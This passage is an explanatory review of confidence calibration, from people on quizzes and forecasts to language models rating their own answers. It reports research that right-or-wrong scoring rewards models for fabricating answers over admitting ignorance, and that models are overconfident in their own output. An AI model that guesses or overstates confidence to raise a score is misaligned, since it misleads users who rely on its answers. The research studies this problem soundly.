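| Resolution | .063 | 0 |
| Uncertainty | .210 | .160 |
| Brier score | .175 | .200 |

Ben gains .05 on Ana in the last part, uncertainty, just by getting more sums right. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest calling this part "knowledge" when people choose an answer and then rate it. The name fits only if people are right at least half the time, because a pupil who gets 10% right has the same uncertainty (.09) as one who gets 90% right. Ana more than makes up the difference with resolution, but most of her resolution (.049) comes from the two sums she judged "incorrect". She did get both wrong, but two sums picked at random from her twenty would both be wrong about 8% of the time.

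The split also shows which errors someone else could correct. The person in Koriat's example gives 90% to every right answer and 89% to every wrong one. His Brier score is .323, worse than the .25 he would get for saying 50% throughout. But anyone who knew his habit could read "90%" as "right" and "89%" as "wrong", which would bring the score to a perfect 0. Nobody could correct Ben's ratings this way, because they don't distinguish his right answers from his wrong ones.

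Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, make a similar argument about machine classifiers, programs that sort things into categories and give a probability for each. Developers can easily add a step that corrects poorly calibrated probabilities, and a classifier that always used each category's overall frequency as its probability would be perfectly calibrated but useless. Ferrer and Ramos therefore want researchers to judge classifiers by proper scoring rules and to use calibration measures only to check whether a system needs this correction. Their argument is persuasive for programs, but a person's calibration matters more when listeners take her percentages at face value.

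### Drawing a calibration curve

To draw a calibration curve, a researcher sorts answers by stated confidence, putting all those between 60% and 69% in one group, for example. She then plots the share of right answers in each group against the group's average confidence. Perfect calibration gives a diagonal line, and points below the line show overconfidence.

Brier's paper has an early example, a table of 85 forecasts. Rain followed half of the forecasts that put its chance at 80% or more, and 40% of those that put it between 60% and 79%. American forecasters had become much better by the late 1960s. Lichtenstein and colleagues report a year of Weather Bureau rain forecasts in which the stated chance was off by an average of 3 percentage points for the nearest period and 5 for the most distant, with more than 16,800 forecasts for each period.

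People do worse on general-knowledge quizzes. A typical question asks whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur. The person chooses an answer and says how likely it is to be right, from 50% (a pure guess) to 100%. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) give these typical results:

| Stated confidence | Answers that were right |
|---|---|
| 70% | about 60% |
| 90% | about 75% |
| 100% | about 80% |

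People were willing to risk money on the answers they called certain, so they meant the 100% literally. Their accuracy rose with their confidence, but a rise of 30 points in confidence brought only about 20 points in accuracy.

When people had no relevant knowledge, their confidence did not predict their accuracy. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked people whether a sketch was by a European or an Asian child, and whether a stock would rise or fall over the next three weeks. People were right about 53% of the sketches and 47% of the stocks, and they were no more accurate when they were more confident. After studying just ten labeled samples of handwriting, people could tell European from American writing 71% of the time. They were also much better calibrated than people who had studied unlabeled samples, who were right 51% of the time.

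### The hard-easy effect

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. In 16 experiments by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, accuracy ranged from 43% to 92%, while average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. The two were strongly correlated (.91), so people noticed how hard the questions were but did not adjust their confidence enough.

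One explanation for overconfidence on quizzes is the choice of questions. In *Probabilistic Mental Models*, Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) argue that people who don't know which of two cities is larger look for a clue and base their confidence on how often that clue is right. In West Germany in 1988–89, a large city with a team in the top soccer league had more inhabitants than one without in 91% of pairs. Someone who relies on this clue and says 91% will be well calibrated on randomly drawn pairs. But quiz writers tend to choose pairs with surprising answers. If 30 of the 100 pairs on a quiz are exceptions, the same person will get 70% right and look overconfident by 21 percentage points.

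Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, tested this explanation by comparing 35 sets of questions that researchers had drawn at random from a defined group, such as all the countries of the world, with 95 sets chosen by other or unstated methods. Average confidence was 73% for both. Accuracy was 72% on the random sets and 64% on the others, so overconfidence was only 1 percentage point on the random sets, compared with 9 on the others.

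Griffin and Tversky had objected that the randomly drawn questions in earlier evidence of this sort were easier. Juslin and colleagues therefore compared sets of chosen and random questions matched for accuracy, which averaged 65%. Overconfidence was still higher on the chosen questions (10 points) than on the random ones (5 points). So the way questions are chosen seems to affect overconfidence beyond making the questions harder, although the studies also differed in many other ways.

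Part of the effect would appear even if people judged themselves perfectly. On a scale from 50% to 100%, people can only err toward underconfidence on questions they always get right and toward overconfidence on questions where they are guessing. Random error in turning a feeling into a number will therefore make people look underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones.

Luck has the same effect, as it did among the students who all rightly expected 14 out of 20. When perfectly calibrated people happen to do badly on a test, it counts as hard and they look overconfident, and when they happen to do well, it counts as easy and they look underconfident. Merkle proves in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence* that perfectly calibrated people will almost always show the hard-easy effect for this reason. Random errors in stating confidence could cancel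 it, but in a typical case their standard deviation would have to be at least 41 points, and estimates from real data are between 12 and 17. Merkle concludes that we can't learn anything about how people judge their confidence from finding a hard-easy effect.

Juslin and colleagues estimated how much of the effect remains once these distortions are removed, using 17 sets of randomly drawn questions from their own laboratory. Before any correction, overconfidence fell by 6.3 points for each 10-point rise in accuracy. After they corrected for the ends of the scale and for luck, it fell by 2 points, with a margin of error of 2.7, so the data are compatible with no effect. However, the data come from one laboratory and cover only randomly drawn questions, and the effect was stronger in the other sets.

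### Ten answers at 80%

Small samples can make even a perfectly calibrated person look badly calibrated. Suppose a woman is 80% confident in each of ten answers and has an 80% chance of getting each one right. She will get exactly eight right only 30% of the time. On average, her success rate will be about 10 percentage points away from 80%, and nearly a quarter of the time the gap will be at least 20 points. With 100 answers, the average gap is still about 3 points.

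These gaps don't cancel out when a researcher averages their size over many confidence levels, because a gap in either direction counts as an error. A person who spreads 60 answers over six levels will therefore seem worse calibrated than one who gives the same level every time, even if both are perfectly calibrated. The same problem affects expected calibration error, a machine-learning measure that groups answers with similar confidence and averages the size of the gap between confidence and success rate. When a model is tested on few questions, or its answers are split into many narrow groups, part of the measured error is due to chance. One remedy is to simulate a perfectly calibrated answerer who states the same percentages and see how large a gap luck alone produces.

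Chance can also hide real miscalibration. In a simulation that Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, a person says 20% when she should say 35%, and 80% when she should say 70%. On a 100-item test, she can have as much as a one-in-two chance of appearing perfectly calibrated. A trainer who gives her feedback after each short test may well tell her to correct the wrong thing.

Researchers usually pool many people's answers to get enough data, but one person's overconfidence can then cancel out another's underconfidence and produce a perfect calibration curve. On a short quiz, one misleading question, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia, can also distort everyone's results.

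### Whether a rating is a probability

Scoring percentages against performance assumes that "60%" means six times in ten. Zawadzka and Higham (2015), in *Judgments of learning index relative confidence, not subjective probability*, doubt that students use percentages this way when they predict their own memory. They had 27 students study 60 pairs of unrelated words for a second and a half each. For each pair, the students stated, from 0% to 100%, their chance of recalling the second word when shown the first. They then took a test and went through the same list twice more. Another 22 students did the same task but bet on each pair instead of giving a percentage, winning a point if they recalled the word and losing one if they didn't.

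| Round | Average stated chance | Recalled | Pairs bet on | Recalled by bettors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 43% | 22% | 43% | 29% |
| Second | 39% | 51% | 52% | 56% |
| Third | 56% | 65% | 69% | 70% |

Students who stated percentages were overconfident in the first round and underconfident in the other two, a common result that psychologists call underconfidence with practice. In the third round, their stated chance of recall was 21 percentage points below actual recall for words they had recalled once before, and 10 points below for words they had recalled twice. They recalled nearly all the words of both kinds, at almost the same rate. The bettors' choices matched their recall for both kinds.

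Zawadzka and Higham conclude that the students knew they would recall these words, and used the percentages to show which memories felt stronger. A third experiment supported the students' ranking. On a test about 40 minutes later, students were more likely to remember words they had recalled twice than words they had recalled once.

The bets are weaker evidence than they seem. With one point to win and one to lose, a student gains points on average by betting on any word she has more than a 50% chance of recalling. A student who wrongly believed that her chance was 75% would still bet on every such word, and her bets would match her near-perfect recall. The bets therefore don't show whether she was ranking the words or underestimating her memory, and she may have been doing either.

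Better evidence comes from experiments that change the rest of the list. In *Recalibration effects in judgments of learning*, Zawadzka and Higham (2016) found that students gave a set of moderately difficult word pairs higher percentages when the experimenters added hard pairs to the list, and lower percentages when they added easy ones. Zawadzka and Higham attribute this to the students changing how much evidence they required for each percentage. If students adjust their ratings to the other pairs on a list, then 60% on one list and 60% on another can mean different chances of recall.

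Researchers who score such ratings for calibration or with the Brier score may be faulting students for something they never tried to do. Discrimination avoids this problem because it depends only on the order of the ratings. In the first experiment it rose from .61 to .83 over the three rounds, on a scale where .5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Students deciding what to restudy, as in the word-pair experiment by Liu and colleagues, also need only the order.

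### Learning the subject or learning to judge

Even when people mean their percentages as probabilities, their calibration can improve without better self-knowledge. In a 1962 study by Oskamp that Lichtenstein and colleagues review, 28 undergraduates used personality-test results to judge whether each hospital patient was there for psychiatric or medical reasons. Oskamp then taught half of them simple rules for reading the results and gave the other half feedback on their calibration.

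| Training | Accuracy | Average confidence | Average gap at each confidence level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for reading the results | 67% → 73% | 78% → 78% | 17 → 10 points |
| Feedback on calibration | 68% → 68% | 78% → 74% | 15 → 11 points |

The students who had learned about the patients improved their calibration at least as much as those who had learned about their own confidence, because their accuracy rose toward their confidence, which did not change. The groups were small, but the example shows why a better calibration score is poor evidence of better self-judgment unless accuracy has stayed the same.

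Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found no sign that expertise helps people judge the limits of their knowledge. The psychology graduate students they tested got 76% right on both psychology questions and general ones, and were equally well calibrated on each. Han and Dunning (2024), in *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, compared experts and non-experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. The experts were less overconfident and more confident in their right answers. But their resolution was as low as the non-experts' on Murphy's measure, and they were at least as confident as non-experts when they were wrong.

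### Forecasting world events

Predictions about politics avoid some of the problems with quizzes, since nobody can write a trick question about future events. In 1975 Fischhoff and Beyth published predictions by 150 Israeli students about President Nixon's trips to China and Russia, such as whether he would meet Mao at least once. The calibration curve for the 1,921 judgments was close to the diagonal, apart from a dip at 70% and errors at 0% and 100%. The students were neither trained nor experts, and Lichtenstein and colleagues could not explain why the students did so well. Luck may have played a large part, since the predictions covered only 15 events.

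Between 2011 and 2015, IARPA, an agency that funds research for the US intelligence services, tested such forecasts on a much larger scale in a tournament. University teams put probabilities on hundreds of questions, such as whether a country would leave the eurozone by a given date. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, and recruited thousands of volunteers.

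Forecasters could change their forecasts while a question was open, so the project calculated a Brier score for each day, on Brier's original scale from 0 to 2, and averaged the daily scores. Someone who says 60% for ten days and 90% for the next ten, about an event that then happens, scores 0.32 a day at first and 0.02 a day later, an average of 0.17. Forecasters can be compared fairly only on the same questions, because someone who answers only easy ones will get a low score without any special skill.

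The Good Judgment Project gave randomly chosen volunteers less than an hour of training in probability. They learned to start from how often similar events had happened before, to average several estimates and to watch for common biases. Their Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than those of untrained volunteers, and their calibration and resolution improved. The project also put the best 2% of its forecasters into teams, and these "superforecasters" stayed ahead in later years. Their lead came partly from sharing information and encouraging one another, as well as from individual skill.

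A forecast of 60% isn't wrong just because the event doesn't happen, though commentators often treat it that way. If a forecaster gives 60% to each of 100 events and is well calibrated, about 40 of them won't happen. If all 100 happen, she was underconfident by 40 points. Lichtenstein and colleagues similarly note that one false statement doesn't invalidate the 70% rating it was given. If only 25 of 10,000 such statements were true, something would be wrong.

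Counting hits and misses ignores how confident each forecast was, as it does with seasonal weather outlooks. Suppose two people forecast the same ten events, of which seven happen. One says 100% every time and the other says 60%. Each has seven hits and three misses, but on the tournament's scale, where lower is better, the first scores 0.60 and the second 0.44. Saying 50% every time would have scored 0.50, which is better than the forecaster who was always certain.

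## Language models that rate their own answers

A language model, the kind of program that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT, will state a percentage if asked how sure it is of an answer. Researchers can score that percentage as they would a quiz player's. It is harder to tell where the number comes from, because the model learns to write by predicting text that is full of people stating how sure they are. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) attributes part of the conflict between findings in this field to differences in method. Some researchers, including most of those in this section, ask the model for its confidence, while others estimate it, for example from the probabilities the model assigns to the words it writes.

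### The same questions for people and chatbots

Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, gave people and chatbots the same five tasks. Both groups picked the winners of American football games and of nine Oscars, guessed what 20 quick sketches showed, and answered two sets of two-option questions. One set was trivia, such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in 2024. The other was about an unnamed American university, so that nobody could look up the answers.

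The table lists the participants. The last two columns give discrimination, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of .5 is no better than chance.

| Task | People | Chatbots (runs of each) | Discrimination, people | Discrimination, chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 502 | ChatGPT-3.5, Bard (9 and 10) | .52 | .55, .60 |
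| Oscars | 106 | ChatGPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Ultra (15) | .58 | .75, .58 |
| Sketches | 164 | ChatGPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Flash (30) | .79 | .76, .74 |
| Trivia | 110 | ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Haiku 3.5 (100) | .50 | .57, .62, .65, .48 |
| University | 110 | ChatGPT-4o, Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Haiku 3.5 (100) | .52 | .54, .58, .52, .54 |

Cash and colleagues collected the data between November 2023 and March 2025, and the chatbots' developers have since released several newer generations. Cash and colleagues saw no sign that the chatbots' self-judgment improved over that period, but the tasks changed along with the models.

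*Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty*, an earlier conference poster by Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie (2024), gives gamma for the first three tasks. Gamma was between .05 and .24 for football and between .52 and .60 for the sketches. For the Oscars, with only ten runs of each chatbot, it was .61 for ChatGPT and .17 for both Gemini and the human participants. The published paper omits gamma after comments from reviewers, so it gives no values for the two later tasks.

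In the football task, people picked 60.6% of the winners and expected to pick 58.7%, a bias of −2 points. Bard picked 56.7% and expected 65.7%, a bias of +9. ChatGPT picked 66.4% and expected 67.1%, a bias of less than +1. Its weekly estimates were off by an average of 9.4 points, compared with 15.7 for people, but it gave nearly the same estimate every week. If someone has a 66% chance on each of 15 games and always estimates 66%, chance alone will put them off by about 10 points on average, so ChatGPT's smaller error doesn't show that it could tell which weeks it would do better.

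Both ChatGPT and the human participants expected to get about 0.6 more of the nine Oscars right than they did, while Gemini's average estimate matched its average score of 6.1.

### Estimates before and after the task

In the last three tasks, people and chatbots estimated their total twice, once after a short practice round with feedback and once at the end. The table shows the bias of each estimate, in questions.

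| | Sketches (20), before → after | Trivia (22), before → after | University (30), before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | +0.7 → +0.5 | −0.4 → −1.8 | +2.5 → +1.3 |
| ChatGPT | +0.7 → +3.6 | +3.3 → +3.4 | +6.4 → +6.6 |
| Gemini | +9.1 → +13.5 | +4.9 → +6.7 | +1.1 → +3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet | – | −2.1 → −1.1 | −0.3 → +1.0 |
| Claude Haiku | – | +1.6 → +0.5 | +3.9 → +3.4 |

People lowered their estimates each time, while the chatbots raised theirs in eight of ten cases. Gemini recognized fewer than one of the 20 sketches on average, yet estimated afterwards that it had got 14 right. Only Haiku lowered its estimates, and both times this brought them closer to its score. Cash and colleagues suggest that people, unlike chatbots, can draw on how a task felt, such as how easily an answer came to mind.

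The human results are weaker evidence of self-knowledge than they first appear. On the trivia, people got 11.5 of 22 right, when guessing would give about 11, and their first estimate was nearly correct. They then lowered it to 9.7, which is below chance. Their confidence in individual answers also did not indicate which ones were right. People may lower their estimates after a hard task simply because they feel discouraged, which makes the estimates more accurate only if they started too high.

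The chatbots' figures also look more precise than they are. A hundred runs of one model give much more similar answers than a hundred people do, as Cash and colleagues acknowledge, so the very small error margins are a poor guide to how another model, or the same model with a different prompt, would behave.

### 88% sure and 79% right

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six sets of questions. Average confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%, a bias of +9 points. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance test and mostly underconfident on easy science questions.

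This is the hard-easy effect again, which Merkle proved luck alone can produce on an ordinary quiz. One of the six sets, *LifeEval*, avoids that problem. It gave each model a person's sex and an age the person had already reached, and asked for the age at death and the chance that this guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers then calculated the actual chance from US life tables, so luck in individual outcomes played no part. On average, the models put their chance of being within one year at 34.2%, when it was actually 9.6%. For 20 years, they put it at 80.5%, when it was actually 92.0%. Random error near the ends of the scale could account for some of this, but the models clearly adjusted their confidence too little as the margin widened.

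Reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem in writing before answering, did much better. On *LifeEval*, their confidence averaged 53.5% and their chance of being right averaged 54.2%. Ordinary chat models averaged 66.5% confidence and a 52.8% chance of being right. Claude Haiku 3 gave almost the same confidence whether its guess had to be within one year or within 20 years. Chat models stated their confidence as a multiple of 5% in 91% of their answers, compared with 61% for reasoning models.

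Excluding uncertain answers may make all the models look better than they are. The researchers dropped 54 replies of "maybe" or "I'm not sure" because they had no rule for scoring them. They also dropped replies they couldn't read, and then kept only the questions for which every model had given a usable answer. This reduced the logic puzzles from 230 to 86. If models tended to hedge or fail to finish on the harder puzzles, the remaining ones were easier than the original set.

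*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the Brier scores of 15 leading models. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models with reasonable accuracy scored worse than a "calibrated-random" baseline. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time but always reports 100% confidence has a Brier score of 0.30, which is worse than the 0.19 for guessing blindly among four options and reporting 25% each time.

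Stated confidence also depends on whose answer the model appears to be rating. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found that six models reported up to 26% more confidence in their own answers than in identical answers that seemed to come from the user. Since the answers were the same, the extra confidence cannot reflect knowledge of the subject. Presenting the model's answer as the user's reduced overconfidence without retraining.

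### Solving the problem in order to predict

Desoete found that children calculated before predicting, even when their teachers told them not to. Similarly, a reasoning model asked whether it can solve a problem may work out the solution in its written reasoning and then report that it can. Its "prediction" is then a postdictive judgment, and it depends on how good the model is at the subject. It is also of little use for deciding whether to send the problem to a stronger model, because the weaker one has already done the work.

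Moran and Whiting (2026) encountered this problem in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, which tested whether models have any knowledge specific to themselves. They asked 20 models yes/no questions about items from six benchmarks covering general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming. One version, used before the attempt, was "Can you answer this without the context paragraph?" Another, used after a model had succeeded with the extra information, asked whether it could have succeeded without it.

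They then compared the models in pairs. When model A predicts that it can answer a question and model B predicts that it can't, A should do better than B if each judgment carries information about the model that made it. Differences in confidence were barely correlated with differences in performance, at .037 for a set of general knowledge questions and .025 for a set of olympiad mathematics. The correlation disappeared for models of similar accuracy. The models largely rated the same factual questions as hard, and differed mainly in how readily they answered "yes".

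The exception was MATH, a set of competition problems, where the correlation was .072 and did not disappear. Moran and Whiting traced it to pairs of one reasoning model and one ordinary model. Using a program that looked for mathematical notation, numbered steps and phrases that announce a solution, they found that reasoning models often solved the problems when asked about their confidence. The correlation was not significant in pairs where both models could do this or neither could.

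Two further results suggest that a model's yes or no is a poor summary of the available information. In six of seven comparisons, the average judgment of all the models predicted a model's success better than its own judgment did, even though the researchers had asked that model 20 times. For GPT-4o on MATH, discrimination was .74 with the average judgment and .63 with its own. On three of the six benchmarks, a simple formula based mainly on the wording of the model's reasoning, including words such as "maybe" and "wait", did better than the model's final answer.

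Moran and Whiting limit their conclusion to yes/no judgments, which can't distinguish slight doubt from strong doubt. Knowing that a question is hard for every model is also useful, even if it isn't self-knowledge.

### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (September 2026) had models predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic without first reasoning in writing. They defined accuracy as the probability that a model puts on the correct option. Before training, the stated confidence of ten fairly small models had a correlation of .04 with accuracy. After training, the correlation was .73 on topics that had not been part of the training.

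The two figures are not quite comparable, because the untrained models stated a number in words, while the researchers read the trained models' predictions from inside the network. The training also left the models unable to answer questions, so Yax and colleagues in effect produced a modified copy of each model that predicts how well the original will do.

The study also tested whether the copies had learned to predict their accuracy or their consistency. A model that puts 95% of its probability on one wrong option is very consistent but has at most 5% accuracy. On medical questions, one model's predictions had a correlation of .94 with its consistency and only .81 with its accuracy. It predicted success on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong answer. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the correlations were .84 with consistency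 and .99 with accuracy. When models trained on arithmetic moved on to science or medicine, their predictions matched their consistency more closely than their accuracy.

Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, and so be unable to detect some of its own errors. Similarly, Koriat's quiz takers were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones on questions that most people got wrong.

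### Where the studies disagree

Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about what a model can report. In *Beyond Confidence*, they had 12 models attempt 38 kinds of task and then rate, from 1 to 10, their confidence, effort, ability and four other qualities, such as how pleasant the task was. Effort and ability usually separated failures from successes better than confidence did. The best rating for each model beat confidence by 7 to 10 points on a 0-to-100 discrimination scale. Some of that gain comes from choosing the best of seven ratings after seeing the results, but effort did well too often for chance to be a likely explanation.

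It is less certain that effort ratings are also better calibrated. An effort rating of 4 is not a probability, so the researchers had to convert the ratings to probabilities, and the choice of conversion affects the result, as it did when "correct" counted as 100% or 80% for Ana and Ben.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues see preliminary evidence that the ratings reflect something specific to each model. Larger models report less effort on the same tasks, and the ratings still predict failure after controlling for an outside estimate of each task's difficulty. This seems to conflict with Moran and Whiting's conclusion, but the two studies measured different things. In *Beyond Confidence*, models gave their main ratings after answering, when they could draw on their own work. The study also pooled tasks as different as word puzzles and physics, so a model could get a good discrimination score partly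 by recognizing which kinds of task are hard for language models in general. Moran and Whiting's comparison of pairs removes that advantage.

The strong results of the reasoning models on *LifeEval* have a similar limit. Guessing an age at death within 20 years is obviously easier than guessing it within one. Across the five reasoning models, stated confidence had an average correlation of .94 with the actual chance of being right, which shows that the models can judge how hard a question is, but not that they can identify their own weaknesses. The trained copies come closest to self-knowledge because they predict consistency, which is a property of the individual model. Moran and Whiting's test of pairs would show whether each copy's predictions fit its own original better than they fit other models.

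### Right, wrong or not attempted

Most tests of language models don't have the model rate its confidence. They mark each answer right or wrong, so "I don't know" scores zero, just like an invented wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this encourages models to make things up. A model with a 5% chance of guessing someone's birthday correctly averages 0.05 points by guessing and zero by admitting ignorance, so training for high scores produces a model that guesses. Moran and Whiting make the same point about training with rewards for correct answers, where a hedge and a confident error both earn nothing.

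One remedy is to let models decline to answer and to score each question as right, wrong or not attempted. Bhattacharyya and colleagues tried this on their harder tasks. In some conditions they also told the model to consider its confidence, the effort needed or its ability before deciding whether to answer. The table shows the percentage of answered questions that each model got right.

| Condition | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3.2 | Gemini 3.0 Flash |
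|---|---|---|---|
| Must answer everything | 28.2 | 38.2 | 52.4 |
| May decline | 32.2 | 44.4 | 52.5 |
| Considers confidence first | 35.2 | 45.7 | 52.8 |
| Considers effort first | 39.4 | 46.9 | 53.0 |
| Considers all three first | 41.5 | 53.4 | 53.2 |

A model can raise this percentage by declining almost everything, so the researchers also scored how well the declined questions matched the ones the model would have got wrong. On that measure, DeepSeek scored higher when it considered only effort (.55 out of 1) than when it considered all three (.48), though considering all three gave it a higher percentage right. Gemini never scored above .07. Its ratings before answering contained information about which questions it would fail, but it hardly acted on them.

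### What a "hallucination rate" divides by

The firm Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, publishes the best-known test of this kind. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a paper by its staff members Jackson, Keating and colleagues, criticizes most benchmarks for rewarding guessing over declining to answer. Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and found that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one on a difficult question.

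The main score, which runs from −100 to 100, adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for declining to answer. A model should therefore answer whenever its chance of being right is above 50%, according to the penalty rule that underlies certainty-based marking.

The firm also publishes a hallucination rate, which it defines as

wrong answers ÷ (wrong + partly right + not attempted).

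The rate covers only the questions the model did not get right. It is the share of those that the model answered wrongly, instead of partially or not at all. The table shows both measures for Ana and Ben, as if they had handed in only the sums they had judged "correct", and for a third pupil who answers just two sums and gets both right.

| | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | Main score | Hallucination rate |
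|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 13 | 3 | 4 | 50 | 43% |
| Ben | 16 | 4 | 0 | 60 | 100% |
| Third pupil | 2 | 0 | 18 | 10 | 0% |

Ben's rate is 100% because he never declines, even though four in five of his answers are right. The rate resembles one minus the specificity in the two-by-two table, and like specificity it can favor someone who knows very little. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, introduced in October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort have the lowest rates, both 4%. (The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before answering.) LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third at 8%.

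Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting has the highest main score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%. If the main score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model answered about 12% of all questions wrongly. That makes its hallucination rate about 57%, since the rate is the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it didn't get right, not among all its answers.

In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate at maximum effort fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, without a loss of accuracy. These figures come from the older version of the test, which included questions that had become too easy. Removing them in October lowered most models' main scores but should have affected the rate less, because the rate excludes questions a model gets right.

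The hallucination rate can also rise when a model learns something. Suppose a model gets 79 of 100 questions right and 12 wrong, and declines nine. If it then answers one of those nine correctly, its rate rises from 12 ÷ 21 (57%) to 12 ÷ 20 (60%). Raschka reports in *AA Intelligence Index* that the firm's overall ranking of models gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. If the ranking simply adds the weighted percentages, the extra right answer adds 0.10 points for accuracy but subtracts 0.14 for the higher hallucination rate, so the model would have scored slightly higher by declining.
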